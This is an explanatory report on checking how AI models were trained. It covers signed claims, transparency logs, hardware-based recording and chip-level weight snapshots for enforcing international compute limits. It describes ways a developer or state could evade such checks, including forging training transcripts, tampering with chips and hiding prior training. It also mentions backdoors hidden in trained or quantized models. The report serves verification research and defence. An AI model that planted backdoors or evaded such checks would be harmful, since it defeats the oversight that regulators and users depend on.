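# Verifying training runs under international compute agreements, compared with developers' own attestations

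## What is being verified, and who has to be convinced?

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside, what a developer did when it made a model. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would want to know whether the other governments were keeping to the limit. Customers and researchers also have to decide how far to believe what companies publish about how they made the models they release. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. By that definition, a developer's account of its own work, or self-attestation, is a claim that still needs verifying.

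### From training run to released model

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during a training run. The computer starts with random weights, measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of data, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one such run in unusual detail. Training Open-1B, a small language model with 1.61 billion weights, took 80,957 steps over about four weeks on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Every 100 steps, the team saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

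The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs according to the research group Epoch AI, which also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for checking training under treaties, gives the speed of one H100 chip as about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, the Grok 4 run would take a single chip almost 16,000 years and 100,000 chips about two months. Some leading models take less computation. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, according to a web forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

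The full record of a run, called its training transcript, consists of the settings, the data in the order the model received it, the checkpoints, and the random seed, which is a number that fixes the run's "random" choices. Outsiders rarely see all of this. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, they can send questions and read answers. With an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, the developer publishes the weights but may keep the data and methods private. A few projects, such as OLMo, also publish the data and methods.

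Four tools from computer security come up in nearly every proposal. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so someone who downloads a model can compare its hash with the one on the developer's website. A digital signature uses a secret key to mark a file as approved by the key's holder. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, as a phone does before it installs an update. A commitment is a hash published now for a document that its owner will reveal later. A forecaster could publish the hash of a prediction before an election and the prediction itself afterwards, and readers would know that nobody had rewritten it. Remote attestation is a report, signed with a key built into a chip, that identifies the firmware or code the chip is running. A hospital might require such a report from a rented computer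 before sending it patient records.

These tools protect files and identify software, but they do not show whether a file's contents are true, because a developer can sign a false training record as easily as an accurate one.

### Why the finished model does not settle the matter

Inspectors mostly cannot tell how a developer trained a model by examining the model itself. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays a contractor to train a model. The contractor could use plausible data and deliver good benchmark scores, yet have skipped part of the work or planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Ordinary tests of the finished model can miss either problem. Donaghy and colleagues note that a backdoor may need only a few data points in a training set of billions of words.

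Weights carry some traces of how they were trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tests that can determine whether two models were trained independently or one descends from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that language models retain a detectable imprint of the order in which they were trained on their data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) shows that the weights of a fine-tuned model (one given a smaller, second round of training) can guide a search for substitute data that trains a model nearly as good. The substitute is not the original data, however, and the paper concludes that it is not yet known how much the weights reveal about the original.

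Traces like these can support a suspicion, such as that one company copied another's model, but they are much weaker evidence that something did not happen. A model may show every expected trace of the declared data and still have learned from other data that its developer did not declare. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out this gap in earlier methods of this kind.

### Why not simply run the training again?

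The other obvious check is for the verifier to repeat the run from the developer's training transcript and compare the results. Shavit rejects this for several reasons, the plainest of which is cost. A repeat takes as many FLOPs as the original. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, and a verifier would have to spend that much again to check one.

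Confidentiality is at least as serious an obstacle. To repeat a run, the verifier needs the data and the settings, which developers guard as trade secrets. The verifier would also end up with a working copy of the model. A state would be unlikely to give a rival its best AI system just to prove that it was trained within the rules.

Rounding also makes training runs hard to reproduce exactly. Computers round the results of calculations with fractional numbers, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. Adding a second 4 changes nothing either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, so repeating the same run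 on a different machine gives results that differ in the last digits. Training feeds the result of each step into the next, so the difference grows. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), which studies the problem in image generators, cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. A verifier who repeated a run and got different weights would not know whether the developer had lied.

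Engineers can now remove this last obstacle. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum in Open-1B's training, the order of the data and the way the chips exchange results, so anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. Their software ran about five times slower than a well-optimised equivalent. Replaying the whole run on one machine was still impractical, so they ask many volunteers to check a few steps each. The project also had no secrets to protect, since it published its data, code and checkpoints. Exact repetition is therefore possible for a small, fully public model, but this work does not reduce the expense of replaying a frontier developer's run or protect the developer's secrets.

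Even an exact match might not be conclusive. Shavit warns that a dishonest developer could construct a second, false transcript that leads to the same weights. In the simplest case, the developer claims that the weights were just the random starting point and that no training had yet taken place. For these reasons, most proposals combine commitments made in advance with recomputation, in which the verifier re-runs only samples of the declared work.

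### Two settings

Shavit calls the party that trained the model the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier. These roles apply both to agreements between states and to a developer's claims to the public, but the parties' powers and motives are very different in the two cases.

Between states, the verifier has to assume that the prover may cheat. Shavit models the prover as a covert adversary, which will break the rules if that is to its advantage, but only if it can still appear to comply. It may employ government hackers, and may even use more computing power to forge a record than the forbidden run used. But an agreement would give the verifier powers that no ordinary customer has. The verifier could require the prover to keep records and open its chips to inspection, somewhat as nuclear inspectors do with reactors, and could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Rival states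 would also have to trust the measuring equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this requires hardware that can detect tampering and that several countries have examined for secret backdoors.

The claims to be verified can be quite narrow. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives as examples the claim that a given set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones, and the claim that training is following code and data that both sides have agreed on.

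An agreement of this kind is still a proposal, but employees of the leading AI companies have begun asking for the means to make one work. On 28 July they published a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and they numbered more than 1,300 within days (Willison, 2026). They warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

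The statement neither asks anyone to slow down now nor specifies the tools. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, that no company can credibly slow down by itself, and that the companies want government-backed arrangements that can confirm a slowdown is happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). By mid-September, Amodei and Altman both thought AI development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

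In the voluntary setting, by contrast, a developer releases a model and decides for itself what to say about the training, in how much detail, and whether to sign it. It has to convince anyone who might rely on the model, including people who download it, companies that build it into products, and researchers who compare it with their own. None of them can demand the training transcript. Liu and Sharma, who write about research papers, describe the reader's choice as trusting the trainer or repeating an expensive run. The typical worry is also less serious than a secret weapons programme. A developer might have trained on the questions of a test whose results it advertises, or left an embarrassing dataset off its list of training data.

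In practice, developers say little. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found that none mentioned measures for establishing a model's provenance, though they caution that developers may have used such measures without documenting them. Outside experts also do not think that fuller statements would be enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They set out four levels of outside audit. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible.

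Much of the technical research deals with situations somewhere between these settings, and its assumptions do not always carry over. For example, Su and colleagues protect a customer against a dishonest contractor by requiring a deposit that the contractor loses if caught. That may well deter a business, but it is unlikely to deter a government that believes a forbidden model would bring it a military advantage.

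### Five guarantees

"Verified training" can refer to several different guarantees, and a method that provides one may provide none of the others. Five guarantees cover the claims that matter in both settings.

| Guarantee | What it assures | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The file or record is the one its signer signed | "The model you downloaded is the file we signed in June." |
| Time order | The record existed in its present form before a stated moment | "We fixed our list of training data before the run began." |
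| Correspondence | The declared training transcript really produced these weights | "This data and these settings gave rise to this model." |
| Compliance | The run in the transcript keeps to a stated rule | "The run used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs." |
| Completeness | No other, undeclared training took place | "We trained nothing else on any of our chips this year." |

Integrity is the easiest to provide. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that signs and hashes the dataset, the model and other files during training, so that anyone can later detect a change. Time order also needs a commitment, which the prover must make before learning anything it could use to cheat. A developer that commits to its list of training data before a run starts cannot tailor the list to the resulting weights. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the contractor must commit to its results before learning which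 parts of the run the checkers will replay.

Correspondence is harder to verify because it connects a document to something that happened inside a computer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for a procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. A verifier who has the true training transcript can count the FLOPs, search the data for forbidden material or test the resulting model against an agreed limit. These compliance checks are worthless if the transcript belongs to a different run.

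Completeness concerns whatever the prover did not declare. A company could publish a flawless transcript for every model it admits to and still have trained another in secret. Shavit acknowledges this limit in his own suggestion that responsible companies voluntarily disclose hashed transcripts. To rule out hidden training, the verifier has to monitor the computers as well as check the transcripts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, then have the prover show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. That would cover a single data centre, which the verifier would have to know about.

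## What does a developer's signed statement about a released model prove?

A signed statement proves who made it and that nobody has altered it since, which establishes its integrity. If the developer also enters it in a public log, outsiders can tell that it existed by a certain date, which gives limited evidence of time order. Readers still have to take the developer's word for correspondence, compliance and completeness, although some newer systems try to reduce that dependence by having hardware or an outside platform record the training.

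### One release, step by step

Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people share models. The release is a folder containing several large files of weights and some smaller files, such as settings and a chat template, which arranges a conversation in the format the model expects.

The company first hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing the files of larger models separately, so that computers can calculate many hashes at once and someone who needs only a few files can check only those. The hashes reveal accidental damage, but they cannot yet be relied on to reveal tampering, because an attacker who can replace a weight file on a website can usually replace the manifest too.

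Signing the manifest provides integrity, so someone who downloads the model doesn't have to trust the hub. Any change the hub made to a signed file would show up as a mismatch. Traditionally, a developer signs with one secret key and must guard it for years, because a thief could use it to sign malicious files in the company's name. Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software, avoids this by letting developers log in with an existing account and giving them a certificate that is valid only briefly. In April 2025, Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer launched the first stable version of a library that signs AI models this way.

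The signature covers only the listed files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other small files, which people often add or change after signing the weights. A developer can block the attack by signing the whole folder, as long as users check the signature when they run the model. According to the paper, this rarely happens on open model hubs.

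Next, the company enters its signature in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or remove old ones. Such logs typically use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the hash would notice. Google points out that a public log prevents an attacker from showing one customer a different signed model from everyone else's. The company can also check the log for signatures it did not make.

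The log shows the order in which records were entered, but not when they were written. If the company logs its list of training data on the day of release, nobody can tell whether it wrote the list before or after the run. To show that it had fixed the list in advance, it would have to log a commitment to the list before training began. CoSAI similarly advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

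The company can also sign claims about how it made the model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose six of them:

| Training claim | What it records |
|---|---|
| Data | The datasets, their versions, and how the developer sampled from them |
| Code | The training scripts and configuration, with their exact versions |
| Software environment | The libraries and system image that the code ran on |
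| Settings | The learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices, as a hash |
| Hardware | The type of chip and the versions of its drivers, as a hash |
| Run | Start and end times, a hash of the training logs, and hashes of the resulting files |

Each signed claim includes the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can attach it to a different model. The settings and hardware appear only as hashes. These tell a reader nothing at release, but if the developer later disclosed the details, a reader could check them against the hashes. The list does not include the total number of FLOPs, which is the figure needed to apply a limit on training. A reader who knew the chip type and the length of the run would still need the number of chips to estimate the total. Tan and colleagues want organisations to check such claims automatically before they let a model into their systems, and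 to quarantine models that arrive without enough evidence. They had planned tests of this idea but reported no results.

When someone downloads the model, their software checks that the signature comes from an identity they accept, then recalculates the files' hashes and compares them with the manifest. If both checks pass, they know that this company made these claims about these exact files by the date in the log.

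How much more a downloader can verify depends on the type of claim. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process and these inputs produced it) and property claims, such as a score on a test. The downloader's software has just checked the integrity claim, and with enough effort the downloader could repeat the test. But the downloader usually has no way to check that the stated process and inputs produced the model.

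### When the statement is false

A company could train its model on the questions from a well-known test and leave that file off its list of training data. If it then hashed the incomplete list, signed it, logged it and bound it to the weights, every check described above would still pass.

Google says that signatures let users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That assumption is sensible if the worry is that a hacker might tamper with a download, but model signing is not meant to catch a developer that misreports its own training. A government checking whether a rival has kept to a treaty cannot make the assumption, because it wants to check the rival's training infrastructure.

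CoSAI recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which the developer makes signed claims. The consumer decides whether to trust that developer, checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claims. This procedure doesn't test whether the claims are true, but if one later turns out to be false, the consumer trusts the developer less.

In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that even developers with no plan to deceive may have reasons to under-report how much training a model needed or how many unplanned changes they made to get it working, because training is often experimental and companies are competing. They also object to the usual comparison between an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a model, and the bills of materials that software companies publish. An outsider can often rebuild ordinary software from the listed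 ingredients and compare the result, but the cost of retraining and the difficulty of getting identical weights rule this out for nearly every AI model.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records running from the training data to the weights, the deployed copy of the model, and each answer it gives. A customer could trace an answer back to a statement about the data. But the link between data and weights is only a field in which the developer enters the hash of its own data statement. Nothing in the signed records shows that training on that data produced those weights.

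Sharif's proposal is also far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The first version appeared on 31 March 2026. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists a second version from 26 August and describes it as an individual submission, outside the IETF's formal publication streams. Drafts expire after at most six months, so the second version will lapse by late February 2027 unless someone renews it.

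### What a signed falsehood is good for

Defenders of signing can reply that a signed false statement is lasting evidence against whoever made it. A developer cannot quietly edit a signed and logged statement, as it could a web page or a model card (the description that accompanies a model on a hub), and it would struggle to deny having made the statement. If a court obtains the developer's real training files two years after the release, investigators can hash them, compare the hashes with the signed list, and show which files the developer left out.

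A signed statement's usefulness as evidence depends on its details. In Sharif's draft, the developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The developer can later prove that a particular document was on the list without revealing the others. This could settle some disputes about what a model learned from, but it cannot show that the developer used nothing else. The draft's example record also has a field in which the developer simply states that all of its data was licensed. That claim would be much harder to disprove than a list of hashes, because the parties might disagree about what counts as a licence.

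Evidence of this kind is useful only after somebody has found out the truth by other means, such as a leak, a lawsuit or an employee who comes forward. A signature does not make any of these more likely. Claims that consist only of a hash are weaker still, since a developer under suspicion could refuse to disclose the original record or say it had lost it. The developer could also claim that its signing key was stolen, though this is less convincing if the entry was in a public log for months and the company never disputed it.

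The threat of exposure also affects developers very differently. A large company that sells to banks and hospitals risks its reputation and, in some places, legal penalties. An anonymous account on a model hub can start again under another name. A state that wanted a forbidden model badly enough might accept being found out a year later, when it would already have the model. Exposure is therefore a fairly strong deterrent for established companies but a weak one under a treaty, where the verifier needs to detect a violation in time to respond.

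### Recording the run as it happens

Training claims are also more believable when something other than the developer records the run as it happens. Three prototypes do this, each relying on a different party or device.

Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute built with the startup Mithril Security. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the server starts, the TPM stores hashes of the firmware and important system files, so a verifier can tell whether anyone has altered them. AICert then issues a certificate that ties the training code, settings and data to the resulting weights.

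AICert was an early proof of concept. It handled only fine-tuning, required publicly available online training data, and ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it or tested its resistance to attack, and its developers did not report its overhead. A verifier would have to trust both the TPM and Microsoft, because the prototype used a virtual TPM that runs as part of the cloud service.

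*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes further by recording each stage of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. It runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change what happens inside. Software in this environment hashes everything that goes in or out, records the settings and changes to the weights, and signs the result with a key created there. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, and all of them go into a transparency log.

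The Atlas team at Intel tested the system by fine-tuning two kinds of small model: BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results. Recording slowed training by less than 8%, but these tests were preliminary. Atlas protected data moving between the main processor and the graphics chips, but the chips themselves, which do most of the computing for large models, offered only limited support for attestation.

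Spoczynski and colleagues treat the developer as a possible cheat, along with the cloud company and the model hub, but they have to trust the log's operator and assume that the hardware has no known flaws. They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing. These assumptions may be reasonable for a customer whose contractor rents machines from a cloud company. They are much less reasonable when a state owns the data centre, because its engineers could take the machines apart.

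*AIBoMGen* avoids the need for special hardware by having a neutral platform run the training. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run any code of its own. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and issues the signed bill of materials. Producing this document took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The added time would plausibly stay small for longer runs too, because the platform does this work separately from the training, although hashing much larger files would take longer.

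The restriction on what code can run on the platform makes the record believable. A developer who could run arbitrary programs might bypass the recording or falsify the result. But the restriction also rules out most serious AI development. The prototype supports only a few approved procedures for simple prediction tasks, using tables or images. The platform also does not check the quality of the data, so a deliberately poisoned dataset will pass if it is in the right format.

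Everyone who relies on the record has to trust the platform's operator, the security of its software and the single key that signs every document. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, but rival states would have to settle whose agency it should be.

If the recorder is trustworthy and secure, these systems can provide correspondence for the run they record. This improves on a statement that a company writes after the fact, because a dishonest company would have to break the hardware or corrupt the platform to falsify the record. But the record doesn't cover earlier training. AICert and Atlas both demonstrated fine-tuning, which begins with weights from an earlier run. A developer could secretly train a model on forbidden data, then fine-tune it under the recorder on a thousand harmless documents. The certificate would be accurate, but it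 would show almost nothing about how the model got its abilities and would not reveal any other training the developer did elsewhere.

### How common is signing in 2026?

According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These signatures show that the files are the ones Nvidia released, but they do not necessarily come with claims about training.

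There seems to be no published count of how many models on Hugging Face have signed weights in 2026, and the best figures are older. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. On Hugging Face, developers could sign individual changes to a model's folder and might mix signed changes with unsigned ones, so a signature did not cover the whole model. Few developers signed at all, and only 20.2% of the signatures were sound. Many common failures are mundane, such as an expired key or a public key that nobody can find.

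From the same comparison, Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that a site's policies affect signing more than developers' knowledge of the risks does. Maven, a site for Java software, requires signatures and has almost complete adoption. On Docker Hub, which provides its own signing tools, every signature was valid. News of major cyberattacks had no measurable effect on signing. This implies that Hugging Face could increase signing more by changing its policies than by publishing guides for developers.

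Signed claims about training appear to be rarer still, though again there is no reliable count. Tan and colleagues say that developers rarely bind claims about training to the models they describe. Developers also often publish little information that they could sign. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials from public pages for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The basic fields needed to identify a model were always present, but fields specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks, were mostly sparse or missing. Because the researchers generated these documents themselves, their number doesn't show how many developers issue their own.

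A developer's signature on a model's weights does not cover the quantized copies that many people download to run the model on a laptop. In a quantized copy, someone, usually not the developer, has rounded the weights to take up less space. That person could sign the copy, but a dishonest person could just as easily sign one with a backdoor in it.

Quantization takes far less computation than training, so outsiders could check it by repeating it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this reliably, and that the file format has no place for some of the details. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the published description, they reproduced one file exactly. After working out two missing details, a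 compiler setting and the precise recipe for rounding different parts of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor.

Exact reproduction matters because other checks can miss small changes. In one test, Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single word so slightly that their statistical checks did not detect it, yet the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Comparing hashes would have exposed the change, provided that unaltered copies were always identical. The compiler setting made copies identical for most of the files they tried, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested. A proposal to make the setting the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use, was still awaiting a decision in September 2026.

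## How could weight snapshots logged on chips expose a forbidden training run?

The recording systems described so far cover only the runs that a developer chooses to record. Under a treaty, the verifier also needs evidence of runs that the prover wants to hide. To get this evidence, Shavit's 2023 proposal would have each chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. The chip's owner would later have to explain every fingerprint.

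### What the chip records

Because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and give each chip one. Each chip updates its shard at every training step, so its memory always holds a current piece of the model.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the shard to the owner's ordinary storage and calculates the shard's hash. It then puts the hash where the owner cannot change it. The firmware can write the hash to a part of the chip's permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its built-in key, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work. In both cases the hash acts as a commitment to the shard.

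Snapshots have to be taken at random times because the owner controls everything else about the chip. If the firmware took a snapshot every Monday at noon, the owner could load a permitted model at 11:59 and put the forbidden one back afterwards. If a signal from a central server triggered the snapshots instead, the owner might delay it long enough to swap the weights.

Snapshots also slow training down. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes one every ten days on average, so in a run on 200,000 chips, one would be interrupted about every four seconds. If each interruption lasted a second and all the other chips had to wait, the run would take nearly a quarter longer. Shavit expects chip owners to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, so their willingness to accept snapshots depends heavily on how quickly a chip can copy and hash its memory.

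### Why one chip can be enough

The owner regularly reports the hashes its chips have logged, each with a hashed training transcript that is supposed to explain it. The verifier picks some of the chips at random, and an inspector checks each one's serial number to confirm that it is the chip the verifier asked for and that the owner has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection could happen in the data centre, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

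If one of these chips logged a hash during a forbidden run, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to the exact weights that were hashed. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which depend on the data, the settings and the random seed, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same ones. The true transcript would reveal the size of the whole run, including the work done on every other chip. Refusing to provide it would also count against the owner.

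One snapshot can therefore expose a run that used 200,000 chips, if the owner cannot fake a transcript that passes the verifier's tests. Shavit leaves open how to design reliable tests.

Owners would also have to keep transcripts of small, permitted runs, because a shard alone does not show how large a run it came from. A university that trained a modest model would need to be able to prove that its run was small.

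### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Let H be the largest run the rules allow, measured in FLOPs. Snapshots from the first H FLOPs of a run are not incriminating, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, in which the second half leaves plenty of incriminating snapshots. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

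s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>))] × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Largest permitted run, in FLOPs | 5×10<sup>26</sup> |
| a | FLOPs that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64×10<sup>19</sup> (one H100) |
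| T | Days the owner spends on the incriminating part of the run | 30 |
| C | Total number of chips the owner has | 10 million |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In the example, the limit is the size of Grok 4's training run, and one owner holds all the world's chips.

Performing 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs in 30 days takes about 193,000 chips, or 1.93% of the 10 million. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have logged at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 1.83% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the verifier would need to inspect about 125 chips a month, or 1,500 a year.

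Doubling that to about 250 a month would raise the chance of detection to 99%. The verifier could instead use the extra inspections to halve H. It would need to do this to be 90% sure of catching a run no larger than Grok 4's, since a limit of 5×10<sup>26</sup> guarantees detection only from 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs.

The verifier can also require fewer snapshots if it inspects more chips. If chips took a tenth as many snapshots, training would lose much less time, but inspectors would have to check about 460 chips a month instead of 125.

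Shavit calculated the number of inspections for several real and projected models, also assuming 10 million chips and a 90% chance of detection. The projected models are larger versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model.

| Size of run (H) | Model of about this size | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10<sup>23</sup> | GPT-3 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56×10<sup>24</sup> | PaLM | 299,000 |
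| 9.9×10<sup>24</sup> | Chinchilla with 280 billion weights (projected) | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10<sup>26</sup> | Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights (projected) | 6,020 |
| 5×10<sup>26</sup> | Grok 4 (the example above) | About 1,500 |
| 1.3×10<sup>28</sup> | Chinchilla with 10 trillion weights (projected) | 58 |

Large runs are much easier to catch because they use more of the world's chips. If the limit were low enough to cover GPT-3, now a very small run, inspectors would have to check almost a quarter of all chips every year.

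Shavit also estimated the staff needed to enforce a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs worldwide. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. At the same rate, two inspectors could handle the Grok 4 example, because its limit is 50 times higher and its chips are slower. Neither figure includes the people who would test transcripts or search for undeclared chips.

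In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. With 15 million chips, the Grok 4 example requires about 190 inspections a month, or 2,300 a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 39 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and inspectors would need to check roughly 490 chips a month, or just under 6,000 a year. About six inspectors could still do this work.

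These updates are approximate. The underlying database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, counts chips sold or shipped, some of which may be in warehouses or broken. It also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Shavit uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Using H100-equivalents is otherwise reasonable because the formula depends on total computing power, not the number of physical chips. However, an owner with both old and new chips could put the forbidden run on the fastest ones so that it occupied fewer chips. The verifier could respond by inspecting fast chips more often.

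The owner would gain little by rearranging the run in other ways. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because the verifier gets more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, since the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so the example treats the whole world as one owner.

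### Chips that never log anything

The formula assumes that every chip runs the logging firmware. To enforce this, chips would have to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that log. Nvidia has used similar controls to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

An owner might still reinstall an older, signed version that predates logging. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that the H100 appears to block such reinstallation, but they doubt that this protection is secure enough to stop a state. The owner might also delay the update until just before an inspection, so an earlier deadline would be needed for proof from the chips that it was installed.

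Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to add them or even to find the chips. Shavit suggests permanently attaching some of these chips to an ordinary processor that can attest to its firmware, but this only helps with chips the verifier knows about. In Epoch AI's January estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents, 1% could perform 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs in about 39 days. As manufacturers sell more chips, the old ones will make up a smaller share of the total, but they can do as much training as before until they wear out.

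Another problem is that scientists run climate models and other simulations on the same chips, and the firmware has no simple way to tell these jobs from AI training. Shavit concludes that some chips will have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable method, and that the guarantee will cover only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored. Even a small exemption could defeat the scheme. Exempting 2% of 10 million chips would leave 200,000 unmonitored, which could perform 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs in 29 days.

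Shavit suggests that all chips could instead save snapshots of their memory and code, which inspectors would later sort into AI training and other work. But a weapons laboratory might be very reluctant to let anyone record its simulations. Chips that only run finished models are the easiest case, because an inspector can check the weights in memory in much the same way.

### Owners who can take the chip apart

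Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's defences, for example by altering its circuits or by extracting its secret key and using it to sign false logs. The proposal includes physical inspections for this reason. If chips could reliably report their own activity, the verifier could read their logs over the internet instead.

The inspections work because most physical attacks leave damage that is very difficult to hide, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Finding a tampered chip is as useful to the verifier as finding an incriminating snapshot. In the Grok 4 example, the owner would have to tamper with nearly all of the 193,000 chips in the run, and inspectors would need to find only one.

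Ansari (2026) makes a similar argument about cost in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A state's laboratories can edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam or probe its internal wiring, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore argues that chips for treaty verification don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

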